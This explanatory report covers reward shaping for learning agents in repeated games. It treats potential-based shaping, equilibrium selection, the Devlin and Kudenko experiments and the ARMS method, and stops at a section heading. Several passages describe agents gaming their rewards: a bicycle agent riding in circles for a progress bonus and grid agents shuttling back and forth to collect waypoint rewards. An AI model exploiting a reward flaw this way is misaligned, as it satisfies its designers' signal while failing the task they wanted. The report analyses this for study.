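# Individual and social reward shaping: how added rewards change the equilibrium that learning agents reach

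## Learning agents, repeated games and added rewards

Reward shaping is the practice of adding artificial rewards to those that a learning agent gets from its environment, either to speed up its learning or to steer it. It usually involves a single agent. For example, a robot rewarded only for leaving a maze will wander for a long time before it gets any reward, so small extra rewards along the way help it learn. When several agents learn together, what one agent learns to do changes which actions are best for the others. A bonus for one agent can therefore move the whole group to a different stable outcome, or make an outcome stable that wasn't stable before. Whether the group ends up better off depends on the game and on what triggers the bonus.

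### How a reinforcement learner learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. It learns from the rewards without being told which action was right. It tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 every round forever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30.

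The workhorse for small problems is Q-learning. Royal Holloway, the London university where Christopher Watkins became a professor, traces the algorithm to his PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, and the first rigorous proof that it converges to a 1992 paper by Watkins and Peter Dayan. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. That number is its current estimate of the total discounted reward it will get if it takes a in s and chooses as well as it can afterwards. After each step, having received reward r and arrived in state s′, it updates the entry:

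Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new evidence. Suppose the estimate for some action stands at 10. The agent takes the action, gets a reward of 4, and arrives in a state whose best action has an estimate of 8. With γ = 0.9 the new evidence comes to 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.2. With α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 10 to 10.12. (With α = 1 it would jump straight to 11.2, and everything the agent had learned about that action earlier would be gone.)

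A learning agent that always took the action it currently rates highest might never discover that another is better, so most Q-learners sometimes explore at random. Under the common "ε-greedy" rule, the agent takes its highest-rated action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all its actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the highest-rated one 95% of the time, because half of the random picks also land on that action.

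Q-learning provably finds optimal behaviour for a single agent in an unchanging environment under two conditions. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) states that the agent must keep trying every action in every state, and its learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. In practice people often keep the rate constant, which breaks the second condition but tends to make learning faster. The guarantee no longer holds when a second agent is also learning, because that agent is part of the first one's environment and keeps changing its behaviour in response to what the first one does. According to the textbook, the known convergence proofs for several learners cover only restricted kinds of games and mostly hold for specific algorithms. So there is generally no single "optimal behaviour" that two Q-learners must find, but one can work out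 where their joint learning process could settle.

### Three games and their resting points

A payoff table lists what each player gets for every combination of actions. Rows are one player's actions, columns are the other's, and the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. The payoffs here come from *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008), which introduced social reward shaping.

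| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an action that earns a player the most, given what the other player is doing. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best response, because it earns a reward of 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium of the single round is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, even though both would get 3 if they both cooperated.

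In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

These are the same four numbers as in the prisoner's dilemma, with the 0 and the 1 swapped. The worst result is now the crash, so the best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve and take the 1. The best response to a driver who swerves is still to go straight. Chicken therefore has two pure equilibria (in which each player picks a single action), one where row goes straight and column swerves, and one where they do the reverse. Mutual swerving has the highest total, 6 against 5 at either equilibrium, but is not an equilibrium itself. The order of the payoffs defines chicken, and the exact numbers vary between authors. Albrecht and colleagues, for example, give each driver 6 when both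 swerve, and when only one does, they give 7 to the driver who goes straight and 2 to the one who swerves.

In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to go to a concert together but disagree about which.

| Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In the two pure equilibria, the friends go to the same concert, either Bach or Stravinsky. Both friends prefer either equilibrium to going to different concerts, but the row player does better in one and the column player does better in the other.

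Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky each have a third equilibrium, in which the players randomise. In chicken, each driver swerves half the time and averages 2. In Bach or Stravinsky, each friend picks their own favourite three times in five, so they go to different concerts on 52% of evenings. Each averages 1.2, which is less than they would get from attending even their less-liked concert together. These mixed equilibria matter less for learners, because a player randomises only while both actions look exactly equally good, and any small shift in its estimates makes it favour one of them.

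Each of the two games therefore has two plausible end points, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the agents will reach. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

### What repetition adds

Learning agents play the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds, so they can remember earlier ones. If an agent remembers only the last round, its state is the pair of moves the two players made, and its strategy can respond differently to each of the four possible pairs. Learning can therefore end at points that don't exist in the single-round game.

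An agent faces an opponent that plays tit for tat, copying the agent's previous move, and both have just cooperated. With γ = 0.9, cooperating forever gives the agent a discounted total of 30. Defecting forever gives 4 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 13. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation gives 4, then 0 while the opponent retaliates, then 3 in every later round, for a total of 28.3. With these payoffs, cooperating is the best response to tit for tat whenever γ is above one third. Below that, the extra point from defecting now outweighs the later loss from retaliation.

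Two agents that learn by playing each other can reach more than one stable outcome. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two ε-greedy agents that remember one round. The agents use an algorithm similar to Q-learning, except that it averages over the values of the agent's possible next actions instead of taking the maximum. Only three strategies can be stable when both agents use them. These are always defecting; grim trigger, which cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round; and win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov), which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round.

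Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift differ in what happens when an agent explores. Under grim trigger, one random defection leads to mutual defection, which ends only if both agents happen to explore at the same time. Under win-stay, lose-shift, it leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both agents cooperate again. Two of the three equilibria therefore allow cooperation, but only win-stay, lose-shift sustains it when agents explore. The list of equilibria depends on which strategies players can use. For players that may also randomise, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* gives four types of symmetric equilibrium, including one in which the players take turns.

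### Basins of attraction

Where a pair of learners ends up depends a good deal on where it starts. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Basins are easiest to see with a learner simpler than Q-learning. This learner holds a belief about the other player, which is the probability that the other will choose a certain action. Each round, it plays its best response to that belief, sees what the other did, and adjusts the belief in that direction. In fictitious play, the oldest version, the belief is the share of past rounds in which the other player chose that action. Albrecht and colleagues note that once the two players' choices form an equilibrium in fictitious play, they stay there in every later round.

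Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used belief learners of this kind to analyse the stag hunt. Each of two players chooses whether to hunt a stag or forage. Hunting together gives each player 2, foraging gives 1 whatever the other does, and hunting alone gives a lower payoff g. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt, and also for both to forage. A player who believes that the other will hunt with probability p does best to hunt if 2p + g(1 − p) is more than 1. The threshold for p is 1/2 when g = 0 and rises to 3/4 when g = −2 (the stag gores the lone hunter).

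If both players start above the threshold, both hunt, both beliefs rise, and they hunt forever. If both start below it, they forage forever. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on whose belief crosses the threshold first. When the two starting beliefs are drawn at random, both players hunt from the outset in a quarter of cases if g = 0, but in only one sixteenth if g = −2. Changing g alters only the payoff of an outcome where the players never settle, yet it changes which equilibrium they are likely to reach, even though the payoffs at both equilibria stay the same. This is a large part of why shaping rewards can affect a group so strongly, and also why they can fail to work as intended.

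Q-learners hold no explicit beliefs, but they drift in much the same way. In the textbook stag hunt, two agents get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. Agents that begin by choosing at random therefore average 2 from hunting stag and 2.5 from hunting hare. Both start to favor hare, which makes stag an even worse choice for the other.

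In chicken the threshold is one half for both drivers, so a driver who thinks the other is more likely than not to swerve should go straight. In Bach or Stravinsky, the row player should choose Bach if it thinks the probability that the column player will choose Bach is above 0.4. The column player should choose Bach only if it thinks the probability that the row player will choose Bach is above 0.6.

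Suppose the row player starts with a belief of 0.7 that the column player will go to Bach, and the column player starts with a belief of 0.5 that the row player will. In the first round, row goes to Bach, column goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. After each round, each player moves its belief a tenth of the way toward 1 if the other went to Bach, or toward 0 if the other went to Stravinsky. Over three rounds, row's belief falls to 0.63, 0.57 and 0.51, while column's rises to 0.55, 0.595 and 0.64. Column's belief is then above its threshold for choosing Bach, so it switches, and both players go to Bach from then on.

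If row learns three times as fast and nothing else changes, its belief drops to 0.49 and then 0.34, so it gives up on Bach after two rounds. Column, at 0.595, still narrowly chooses Stravinsky. They therefore settle on Stravinsky, which is column's favourite and the worse of the two equilibria for row, the faster learner.

Each learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma starts from a table of estimates, and researchers have to measure the basins by running the learners. Barfuss and Meylahn did this with slightly different payoffs (1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and, in one version, 1.5 for a lone defector and −0.2 for a lone cooperator). They first removed the randomness from the learning process and started the agents from 250 random tables. At most 40 to 50% of these starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only when the learning and exploration rates were below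 about 0.1. In a version with a learning rate of 1, where agents switch immediately to their best responses, the share never exceeded 1.6%.

When they restored the randomness, the share of pairs ending in win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80%, about double the share without it. They hypothesize that chance runs of good or bad rewards knock a pair out of the other two equilibria more easily than out of this one. If so, real, noisy learners can leave a basin of attraction, and where they end up depends on how long they run as well as where they start.

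### Shaping rewards, individual and social

Babes and colleagues define shaping rewards as "imaginary rewards" that a learning algorithm receives on top of the actual reward from the environment, to encourage desirable behaviour during learning. The agent updates its estimates using the sum of the two, but only the actual reward counts when judging whether shaping helped the agent.

An individual shaping signal depends only on the agent's own state or action. For example, someone might allow herself a square of chocolate every time she does the washing-up, whether or not her flatmate does any. A social shaping signal depends on what other agents do or receive. The chocolate would be a social signal if she took it only on days when she and her flatmate had both washed up.

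Individual and social bonuses of the same size can have quite different effects. If each player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma gets 2 extra points for cooperating, cooperation earns 5 against a cooperator, where defection earns 4, and 2 against a defector, where defection earns 1. Cooperation is then the best response whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. If the players get the 2 points only when both cooperate, mutual cooperation still earns each of them 5 and is an equilibrium. But a lone cooperator gets 0, where defecting would earn 1, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The social bonus turns the dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where cooperating is the better choice only if the other player cooperates with probability above one half, so the players may not reach mutual cooperation.

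The individual bonus loses this advantage when the other player always defects. The agent with the individual bonus keeps cooperating and gets a real reward of 0 each round, because the 2 bonus points make cooperating worth more to it than defecting. The agent with the social bonus learns to defect and gets a real reward of 1.

"Social" has two easily confused senses in this literature. Babes and colleagues use "social reward shaping" to mean reward shaping applied where several agents learn. Their signal uses potential-based shaping, a form of added reward that cancels out over time, to attach a value to each combination of the two players' last moves. They tested whether a learner with this signal could get a learner without it to cooperate. The signal does not refer directly to how well the other player is doing.

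In the second sense, the signal depends on what others receive. Peysakhovich and Lerer call an agent prosocial if it maximises a weighted average of its own reward and its partner's, (1 − α)R_i + αR_j, where α is now the weight on the partner's reward, not the learning rate. Equivalently, the agent maximises U_i = R_i + wR_j, with a social weight w = α/(1 − α). Equal concern for both players means α = 0.5, or w = 1. A negative w makes the agent spiteful. A prosocial flatmate would get some pleasure from anything that makes the other's day better, whether or not it involves washing-up.

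In a fixed payoff table, a reward that depends on the partner's payoff is a special case of one that depends on joint behaviour, because the moves determine the payoffs and adding w times the partner's payoff adds a fixed number to each cell. But no value of w reproduces a bonus paid only for mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma the partner earns most, 4, when it defects against a cooperator, so any positive w adds more to that cell than to mutual cooperation. The two kinds of reward also require different information. For a joint-behaviour bonus, the designer must know in advance which combinations of moves to encourage, and the agent must observe the other's moves. A reward based on the partner's payoff doesn't require that judgement, but somebody has to measure the payoff.

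## Potential-based shaping: the same equilibria, a different end point

A shaping reward can teach the wrong behavior even when only one agent is learning. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. They gave the agent a bonus for making progress toward the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it collected the bonus on one half of each lap and lost nothing on the other half. If five of the ten steps in a lap are toward the goal and each of those five earns a bonus of 1, the agent gains 5 points per lap for as long as it circles.

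One fix is to penalise the agent for riding away from the goal by as much as it is rewarded for riding toward it, so that a full lap adds nothing to its total reward. Potential-based shaping generalises this to any task.

### Why the bonuses cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that the well-known failures of this kind came from bonuses that lacked a particular form. In that form, the designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. For the bicycle, the potential could rise as the distance to the goal falls. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it then receives this shaping reward on top of the environment's reward:

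F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's own discount factor. Suppose the agent passes through the states s0, s1, s2, s3 and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards are:

- first step: γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)
- second step: γ²Φ(s2) − γΦ(s1)
- third step: γ³Φ(s3) − γ²Φ(s2)

The agent gains γΦ(s1) on the first step and loses it on the second. It gains γ²Φ(s2) on the second step and loses it on the third. After n steps, only −Φ(s0) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s0).

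The agent is already in s0 and can't change it, so everything it might do from there loses the same amount. Whatever was best without shaping is therefore still best with it, and riding in circles no longer helps.

In tasks that end, designers also set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise, when the agent stops after n steps in state sₙ, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays in the sum, and the agent may prefer one final state to another because of it.

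Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding potential differences is the only change that is safe in every environment. Any other bonus that depends on transitions between states makes the agent learn a worse policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment can choose from more changes, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve a task's optimal policies.

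### A head start in the Q-table

Potential-based shaping changes every total by the same amount, but it still affects learning because the agent doesn't know the totals at the beginning. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with this shaping behaves like one without it whose Q-table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

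One update shows why. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and suppose an agent moves from a state with potential 4 to a state with potential 10 and receives no reward from the environment. The shaped agent's table starts at 0 everywhere. Its shaping reward is 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so its estimate for the action rises by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, from 0 to 0.5. The other agent gets no shaping reward, but its table starts at 4 for the first state and 10 for the second. Its update target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 5 above its current estimate of 4, so its estimate also rises by 0.5, from 4 to 4.5.

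Wiewiora proved by induction that, as long as the two agents have the same experiences, their estimates for a state s differ by Φ(s) for every action. An agent that chooses by comparing its estimates for the actions in a state, as greedy and ε-greedy agents do, therefore chooses each action with the same probability with either set.

At first, the head start favours no action over another in the same state. As the agent tries actions, its estimates rise for those that lead to high-potential states and fall for those that lead to low-potential states, so it begins to repeat the actions with higher estimates. The environment's rewards eventually outweigh the head start, but by then the potential has influenced which states the agent visited and what it learned about.

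*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, because the equivalence assumes that both agents see the same sequence of samples. The objection holds for any two actual runs, since chance will make them differ sooner or later. But if two agents choose with the same probabilities after every possible history, then each possible run has the same probability for both. For agents with a Q-table, averages over many runs should therefore be the same. Wiewiora's proof doesn't cover large problems where a neural network replaces the table. In those problems, shaping may be easier than setting a suitable starting value for every state.

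The equivalence also means that the overall level of the potentials matters, as well as the differences between them. Adding 10 to the potential of every state makes the agent start with higher, more optimistic value estimates. Whatever action it tries then turns out worse than estimated, so it switches to others and explores widely. Wiewiora points out that this can make an enormous difference when the agent has to find a goal. Starting values that are too low can make the learning time exponential in the size of the problem, while optimistic ones keep it polynomial in deterministic environments. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows on a 25-by-25 grid that, even when each state's potential was its true optimal value, whether the agent could easily recognise the best actions depended entirely on the initial Q-values.

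### The same equilibria for several agents

Babes and colleagues used potentials in the prisoner's dilemma in 2008, before anyone had published a proof that the single-agent results carry over to games. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that they do in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. Their proof holds the strategies of all agents but one fixed. Whatever sequence of states the remaining agent's actions produce, shaping changes its total reward by the same amount, −Φ(s0), so its best response to the others doesn't change. Since this is true of every agent, the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original, however many of the agents receive shaping.

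We can check this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, again with γ = 0.9. The agent starts in the state where both players have just cooperated. Its potential is 10 in that state and 0 in the other three.

- **Cooperating forever:** the agent gets 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 every round, which adds up to −10.
- **Defecting forever:** it gets −10 in the first round, when it leaves the state, and 0 after that.
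- **Defecting once:** it gets −10 on leaving, 9 when mutual cooperation resumes two rounds later, and −1 in every round from then on. The discounted total is again −10.

Cooperating forever is now worth 20 instead of 30, defecting once 18.3 instead of 28.3, and defecting forever 3 instead of 13. Each value falls by 10, so their order and the gaps between them stay the same. The agent loses a point every round that it cooperates, even though the designer wants cooperation, but it loses all 10 at once if it stops.

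Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, reached the same result independently and also proved the converse for games: if a shaping reward doesn't have the potential-based form, it changes the equilibrium in some game. They prove this by building such a game from two routes between the same two states, one direct and one with a stop on the way. Suppose the bonuses along the detour add up to 2 more than the bonus on the direct route. Potentials could not produce this gap, because the potential of the stop would cancel out. If the environment's own reward is 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, shaping makes a player switch from the direct route to the detour.

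Other kinds of bonus don't do damage in every game, but a designer who uses one has to check its effect on the game at hand. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the 2 points for cooperating were added precisely to remove mutual defection as an equilibrium. Potential-based shaping can't remove an equilibrium, so it can't get a group out of a bad one when that is the only equilibrium the game has.

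### Why the end point can still move

A single Q-learner that meets the usual conditions reaches an optimal policy with or without shaping, and the quality of the potential affects only how long that takes. Several Q-learners, however, may have more than one equilibrium they can reach.

Devlin and Kudenko showed that Wiewiora's result still holds when other agents are learning too. A shaped agent behaves exactly like an unshaped agent with a different initial Q-table, and it affects the other agents in the same way. For tabular Q-learners, a fixed potential therefore changes the group's starting point but leaves the equilibria and their basins of attraction unchanged. If the new starting point is in a different basin, the group ends at a different equilibrium.

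Changing one agent's starting point can change which equilibrium all the agents reach, because the others learn from what that agent does. This also happens with the belief learners in Bach or Stravinsky, which have no Q-tables. They settled on Bach when column began with a belief of 0.5 that row would go there. If column begins with a belief of 0.2 instead, it goes to Stravinsky for six rounds rather than three. Row's belief that column will go to Bach then falls to 0.37, below the threshold of 0.4 at which row switches. Both settle on Stravinsky, although row's starting belief and the payoffs are the same as before.

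Potential-based shaping may change which behaviour agents learn, but it still guarantees that they could also have learned that behaviour without shaping (Devlin, 2013, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

This makes it harder to say what a good potential is. For a single agent, Ng and colleagues suggested setting each state's potential to its value under optimal play, or the designer's best approximation of it. For games, Lu and colleagues recommend using the state's value in equilibrium, but note that a designer rarely knows enough about the environment to calculate it. If a game has several equilibria, a state can also be worth more in one than in another, so the designer has to choose which equilibrium's values to use, and thereby which equilibrium to favour.

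### A test on Boutilier's coordination game

Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game based on one by Craig Boutilier. Two agents each have two actions, a and b. The first agent's opening choice takes both agents either down a safe branch, where they get 9, or into a risky state, where both choose again. They get 10 if they choose the same action there and −10 if they choose different ones.

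There are three equilibria: the first agent takes the safe branch, it enters the risky state and both agents choose a, or it enters and both choose b. Miscoordination isn't an equilibrium, because the first agent could do better by taking the safe branch. If the agents match with probability p, entering the risky state is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), which exceeds the safe branch's 9 only when p is above 0.95. Agents that are still choosing at random match half the time and average 0 in the risky state, so they do better on the safe branch.

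Devlin and Kudenko ran ε-greedy Q-learners with γ = 1 for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. Without shaping, the agents reached the best outcome in 72% of cases. A second group received potentials of 5 for the start, 10 for the risky state, 15 for the state that follows a match, and 0 elsewhere. These agents all reached the best outcome, and after 2,000 episodes they were already more likely to coordinate than the unshaped agents ever became.

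The head start keeps the agents entering the risky state while they are still bad at coordinating, which is when unshaped agents may give up on it. With α = 0.1, the first agent's estimate for entering the risky state moves from 5 toward 10 on the first try, to 5.5, while its estimate for the safe branch moves from 5 toward 0, to 4.5. In the risky state, ignoring the environment's own rewards, a match raises an agent's estimate from 10 to 10.5 and a mismatch lowers it to 9. The agents still have to learn together which action to match on, because two a's and two b's lead to the same state, so the potentials don't favor either.

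For a third group, the researchers moved the potential of 15 from the state that follows a match to the state that follows a mismatch. The share of agents reaching the best outcome fell to 0%. The agents settled on the safe branch rather than learning to miscoordinate, and they took about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for unshaped agents. The potential probably drew them into mismatches, where the real reward of −10 made the risky state seem so bad that the first agent stopped entering it before the pair had learned to match.

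Finally, Devlin and Kudenko tried bonuses that were not potential-based. Agents got 5 for entering the start state, 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for entering the state that follows a mismatch, and lost nothing on leaving. These agents learned to miscoordinate because the bonuses made a mismatch worth 5 + 10 + 30 − 10 = 35, compared with 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 for a match and 5 + 9 = 14 for the safe branch. Miscoordination became an equilibrium of the game with bonuses, although it earns the agents −10 in the real game.

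The experiment shows that potential-based shaping limits the damage from a badly chosen reward but doesn't prevent it. The agents with the bad potential got 9 when they could have got 10, while the agents with the bad bonuses got −10. The bad potential could have done much more damage in a game whose second equilibrium was much worse than its first. The second group's perfect score depended on a designer who already knew which state the agents should reach.

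### Potentials that change during learning

The proofs so far assume that each state's potential stays the same. Designers often want to revise potentials as they learn more about a task, or to have a program generate them during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is allowed on one condition. The amount the agent loses on leaving a state must be the potential that the state had when the agent arrived:

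F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the agent entered s, and t′ is when it entered s′. Suppose an agent enters a state with a potential of 10, and the designer raises the potential to 20 while the agent is there. The agent must still lose only 10 when it leaves, so that the terms cancel as before and the equilibria stay the same. If it lost 20, an uncancelled −10 (suitably discounted) would remain in its total, and it might start avoiding that state for no good reason.

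If the potential changes during learning, shaping is no longer equivalent to setting the initial Q-values, because those values can't reflect later changes. A changing potential can keep influencing exploration throughout learning, which initial Q-values can't.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the extreme case, in which a state gets a new random potential every time an agent enters it. A single agent in a maze still learned the shortest route, which took 41 steps, though more slowly than without shaping. The same happened when they biased the random potentials to encourage movement away from the goal. The agent could settle even though its shaping rewards never did, contrary to what earlier researchers had thought.

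They then returned to Boutilier's game, with the safe branch now worth 5. Unshaped agents coordinated in under 10% of cases. Agents with random potentials coordinated more often, even when those potentials favored the state after a mismatch, with values between 35 and 50 for that state and between 0 and 15 for every other. No group settled on miscoordination. Devlin and Kudenko attribute the improvement to the changed exploration. The random rewards presumably kept the agents from settling on the safe branch too early, which mattered more in this game than which states the potentials favored.

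Unshaped agents coordinated in 72% of cases when the safe branch gave a reward of 9, but in under 10% when it gave only 5, although a worse alternative should make coordination more attractive. The two experiments also differed in how the agents learned. The second lasted 500 episodes, used a high learning rate of 0.5, and reduced exploration by 1% per episode from a starting value of 0.3. The percentages therefore depend on the learning settings as well as the game, and how much shaping can add depends on how well unshaped agents would have done with the same settings.

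### Discount factors, single-state games and action potentials

The γ in the shaping formula must equal the learner's discount factor. Suppose the learner uses 0.95 and moves from a state with potential 0 to a state with potential 10, where it stays. If the formula also uses 0.95, the learner gets 9.5 on arrival and then loses 0.5 every round, for a discounted total of zero. If the designer uses 1 in the formula instead, the learner gets 10 on arrival and loses nothing afterwards. This gives it an incentive to go to states with a high potential and stay there.

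In practice, people sometimes accept a mismatch between the discount factors for shaping and learning. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, trained up to eight agents to take items through a simulated factory, with a factor of 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most experiments. They judged the practical effect negligible in their case, based on an experiment in which both factors were 1. This is weak evidence for other cases, because that experiment also had a different number of agents and added an emergency signal that the agents had to obey. More importantly, potential differences were the only rewards these agents received, so there was no original objective for the shaping to preserve or distort.

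A more basic restriction is that potential-based shaping can't express a preference for cooperation in the games in this report if the agent doesn't remember earlier rounds. The prisoner's dilemma, chicken and Bach or Stravinsky each have a single state. Such an agent always moves from that state to itself, so its shaping reward is γΦ − Φ in every round, whatever either player does. With Φ = 10 and γ = 0.9, this is −1, which changes the row player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma from 3, 0, 4 and 1 to 2, −1, 3 and 0 without changing the differences between them. The potential can still make a learner more or less optimistic at the start.

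One solution is to let the state record the previous round's moves. Babes and colleagues did this, using potentials they derived from the strategy Pavlov. The extra equilibria come from the memory, not from the potentials, since they also exist for unshaped agents with the same memory.

The signal is individual if the potential depends only on the agent's own last move, and social if it depends on both players' moves. Neither kind changes the equilibria as long as the signal has the potential-based form. But the two kinds make different experiences more likely, so the agents may reach different equilibria.

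The other solution is to attach potentials to actions as well as states, so that the shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). Wiewiora proposed this in 2003 with Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan. The terms still cancel except for −Φ(s0, a0), which depends on the agent's first action. To avoid a bias against actions with a high potential, the agent has to add the potential back to its estimates when it chooses an action. In 2011, Devlin and Kudenko expected their result about equilibria to extend to this kind of shaping, but they did not prove it.

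### Learning the shaping reward from rankings

All of these methods need a designer or a program to supply the potentials. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) instead derives the shaping reward from the agents' own experience, for tasks in which the environment's rewards are rare. The method alternates between two phases. In one, the agents learn from the current shaping reward, which entirely replaces the environment's reward. In the other, a neural network compares pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour and adjusts the shaping reward so that it ranks each pair as the environment's reward does.

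Abboud and Gal prove that if the two rewards rank every possible course of events identically for each agent, given what the others do, the game keeps the same Nash equilibria. This allows many more changes than potentials do, because the gaps between outcomes can change as long as their order stays the same. The theorem requires an environment without chance, because when outcomes are uncertain, an agent has to weigh how much better one is than another, which the order alone doesn't determine.

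The other agents mustn't randomise either, as chicken shows. Raising the payoff for going straight against a driver who swerves from 4 to 5 leaves the order of the four payoffs unchanged. But against an opponent who swerves half the time, going straight now averages 2.5 instead of 2, while swerving still averages 2. A different mixed equilibrium therefore replaces the one in which both drivers swerve half the time, though the two pure equilibria survive. Pot

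entials preserve mixed equilibria too, because they don't change the differences between the payoffs of an agent's actions.

In practice, the learned ranking is also only approximate. The network compared stretches of 16 steps, but in most experiments the environment gave rewards only every 20 steps, so some stretches contained no reward. The theorem supports designing the method this way, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the agents the method produces.

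The experiments used 8, 16 or 32 agents that had to reach one goal after another on a 20-by-20 grid without blocking each other. The environment gave an agent a reward of 0.01 for each waypoint it entered along a planned path. Abboud and Gal compared ARMS against two baselines, one without shaping and one with a potential based on distance to the goal. With 16 agents learning independently and rewards delivered every 20 steps, the average cumulative reward was 1,213 without shaping, 1,307 with the potential and 2,156 with ARMS. With rewards delivered every 30 steps, the averages were 763, 905 and 1,800. ARMS had no advantage when the environment delivered rewards at every step.

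These totals don't show that the agents that had learned with ARMS at the original, low level of exploration hardly ever reached a goal. Sixteen of them together reached 0.002 goals per step, or about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. Many had learned to move back and forth and collect the waypoint reward half the time, because an agent got 0.01 for entering a waypoint and lost nothing for leaving it. The bicycle agent rode in circles for the same reason, except that here the exploitable reward came from the environment. A shaping reward that copies the environment's ranking will also copy this flaw.

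Agents reached more goals when Abboud and Gal raised the exploration coefficient from 0.023 to 0.35. The goal rate for 16 agents rose to 0.031, or about eight goals per episode. For 32 agents it rose from 0.010 to 0.118, or about thirty goals per episode, roughly one per agent. On 50 maps not seen in training, 32 agents trained with ARMS and the higher coefficient had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 with the distance potential and 7.8 without shaping. The published goal rates cover only agents trained with ARMS, so they don't show whether the learned reward got more agents to their goals than the simpler methods would have.

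## A shaped learner that leads another

Babes and colleagues tested their shaped learner with two partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The shaped learner had to lead the first, a plain Q-learner, to cooperate. The second partner never changed its strategy, and with that partner the shaped learner had to protect its own reward.

### Leaders and followers

The test uses a distinction between leaders and followers from *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone's earlier study of how software agents might negotiate through their moves alone. A follower, such as Q-learning, treats its partner's behaviour as fixed and looks for the best response to it. A leader assumes its partner will adapt, and acts so that the partner's best response is the one the leader prefers. Tit for tat never learns, but it is a good leader because a partner that adapts to it learns to cooperate.

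A leader and a follower usually do well together. Two followers may settle on a poor outcome that neither tried to avoid, and two leaders may each wait for the other to give way. AT&T Labs-Research slides on the same work give an example from the game of chicken. A leader called Bully, which relies on its partner to back down, beats followers but does badly against another Bully. Godfather, a leader that works like tit for tat, doesn't have this problem.

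An agent often can't know which kind of partner it will meet, so Babes and colleagues wanted one that could both lead and follow. To pass as a leader, it had to average nearly 3, the reward for mutual cooperation, against a Q-learner. To pass as a follower, it had to average nearly 4 against a partner that always cooperates, which it can only do by defecting. Exploiting the partner therefore counts as success in the follower test, although the pair's total falls from 6 to 4 per round and the partner gets nothing.

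### Why Pavlov

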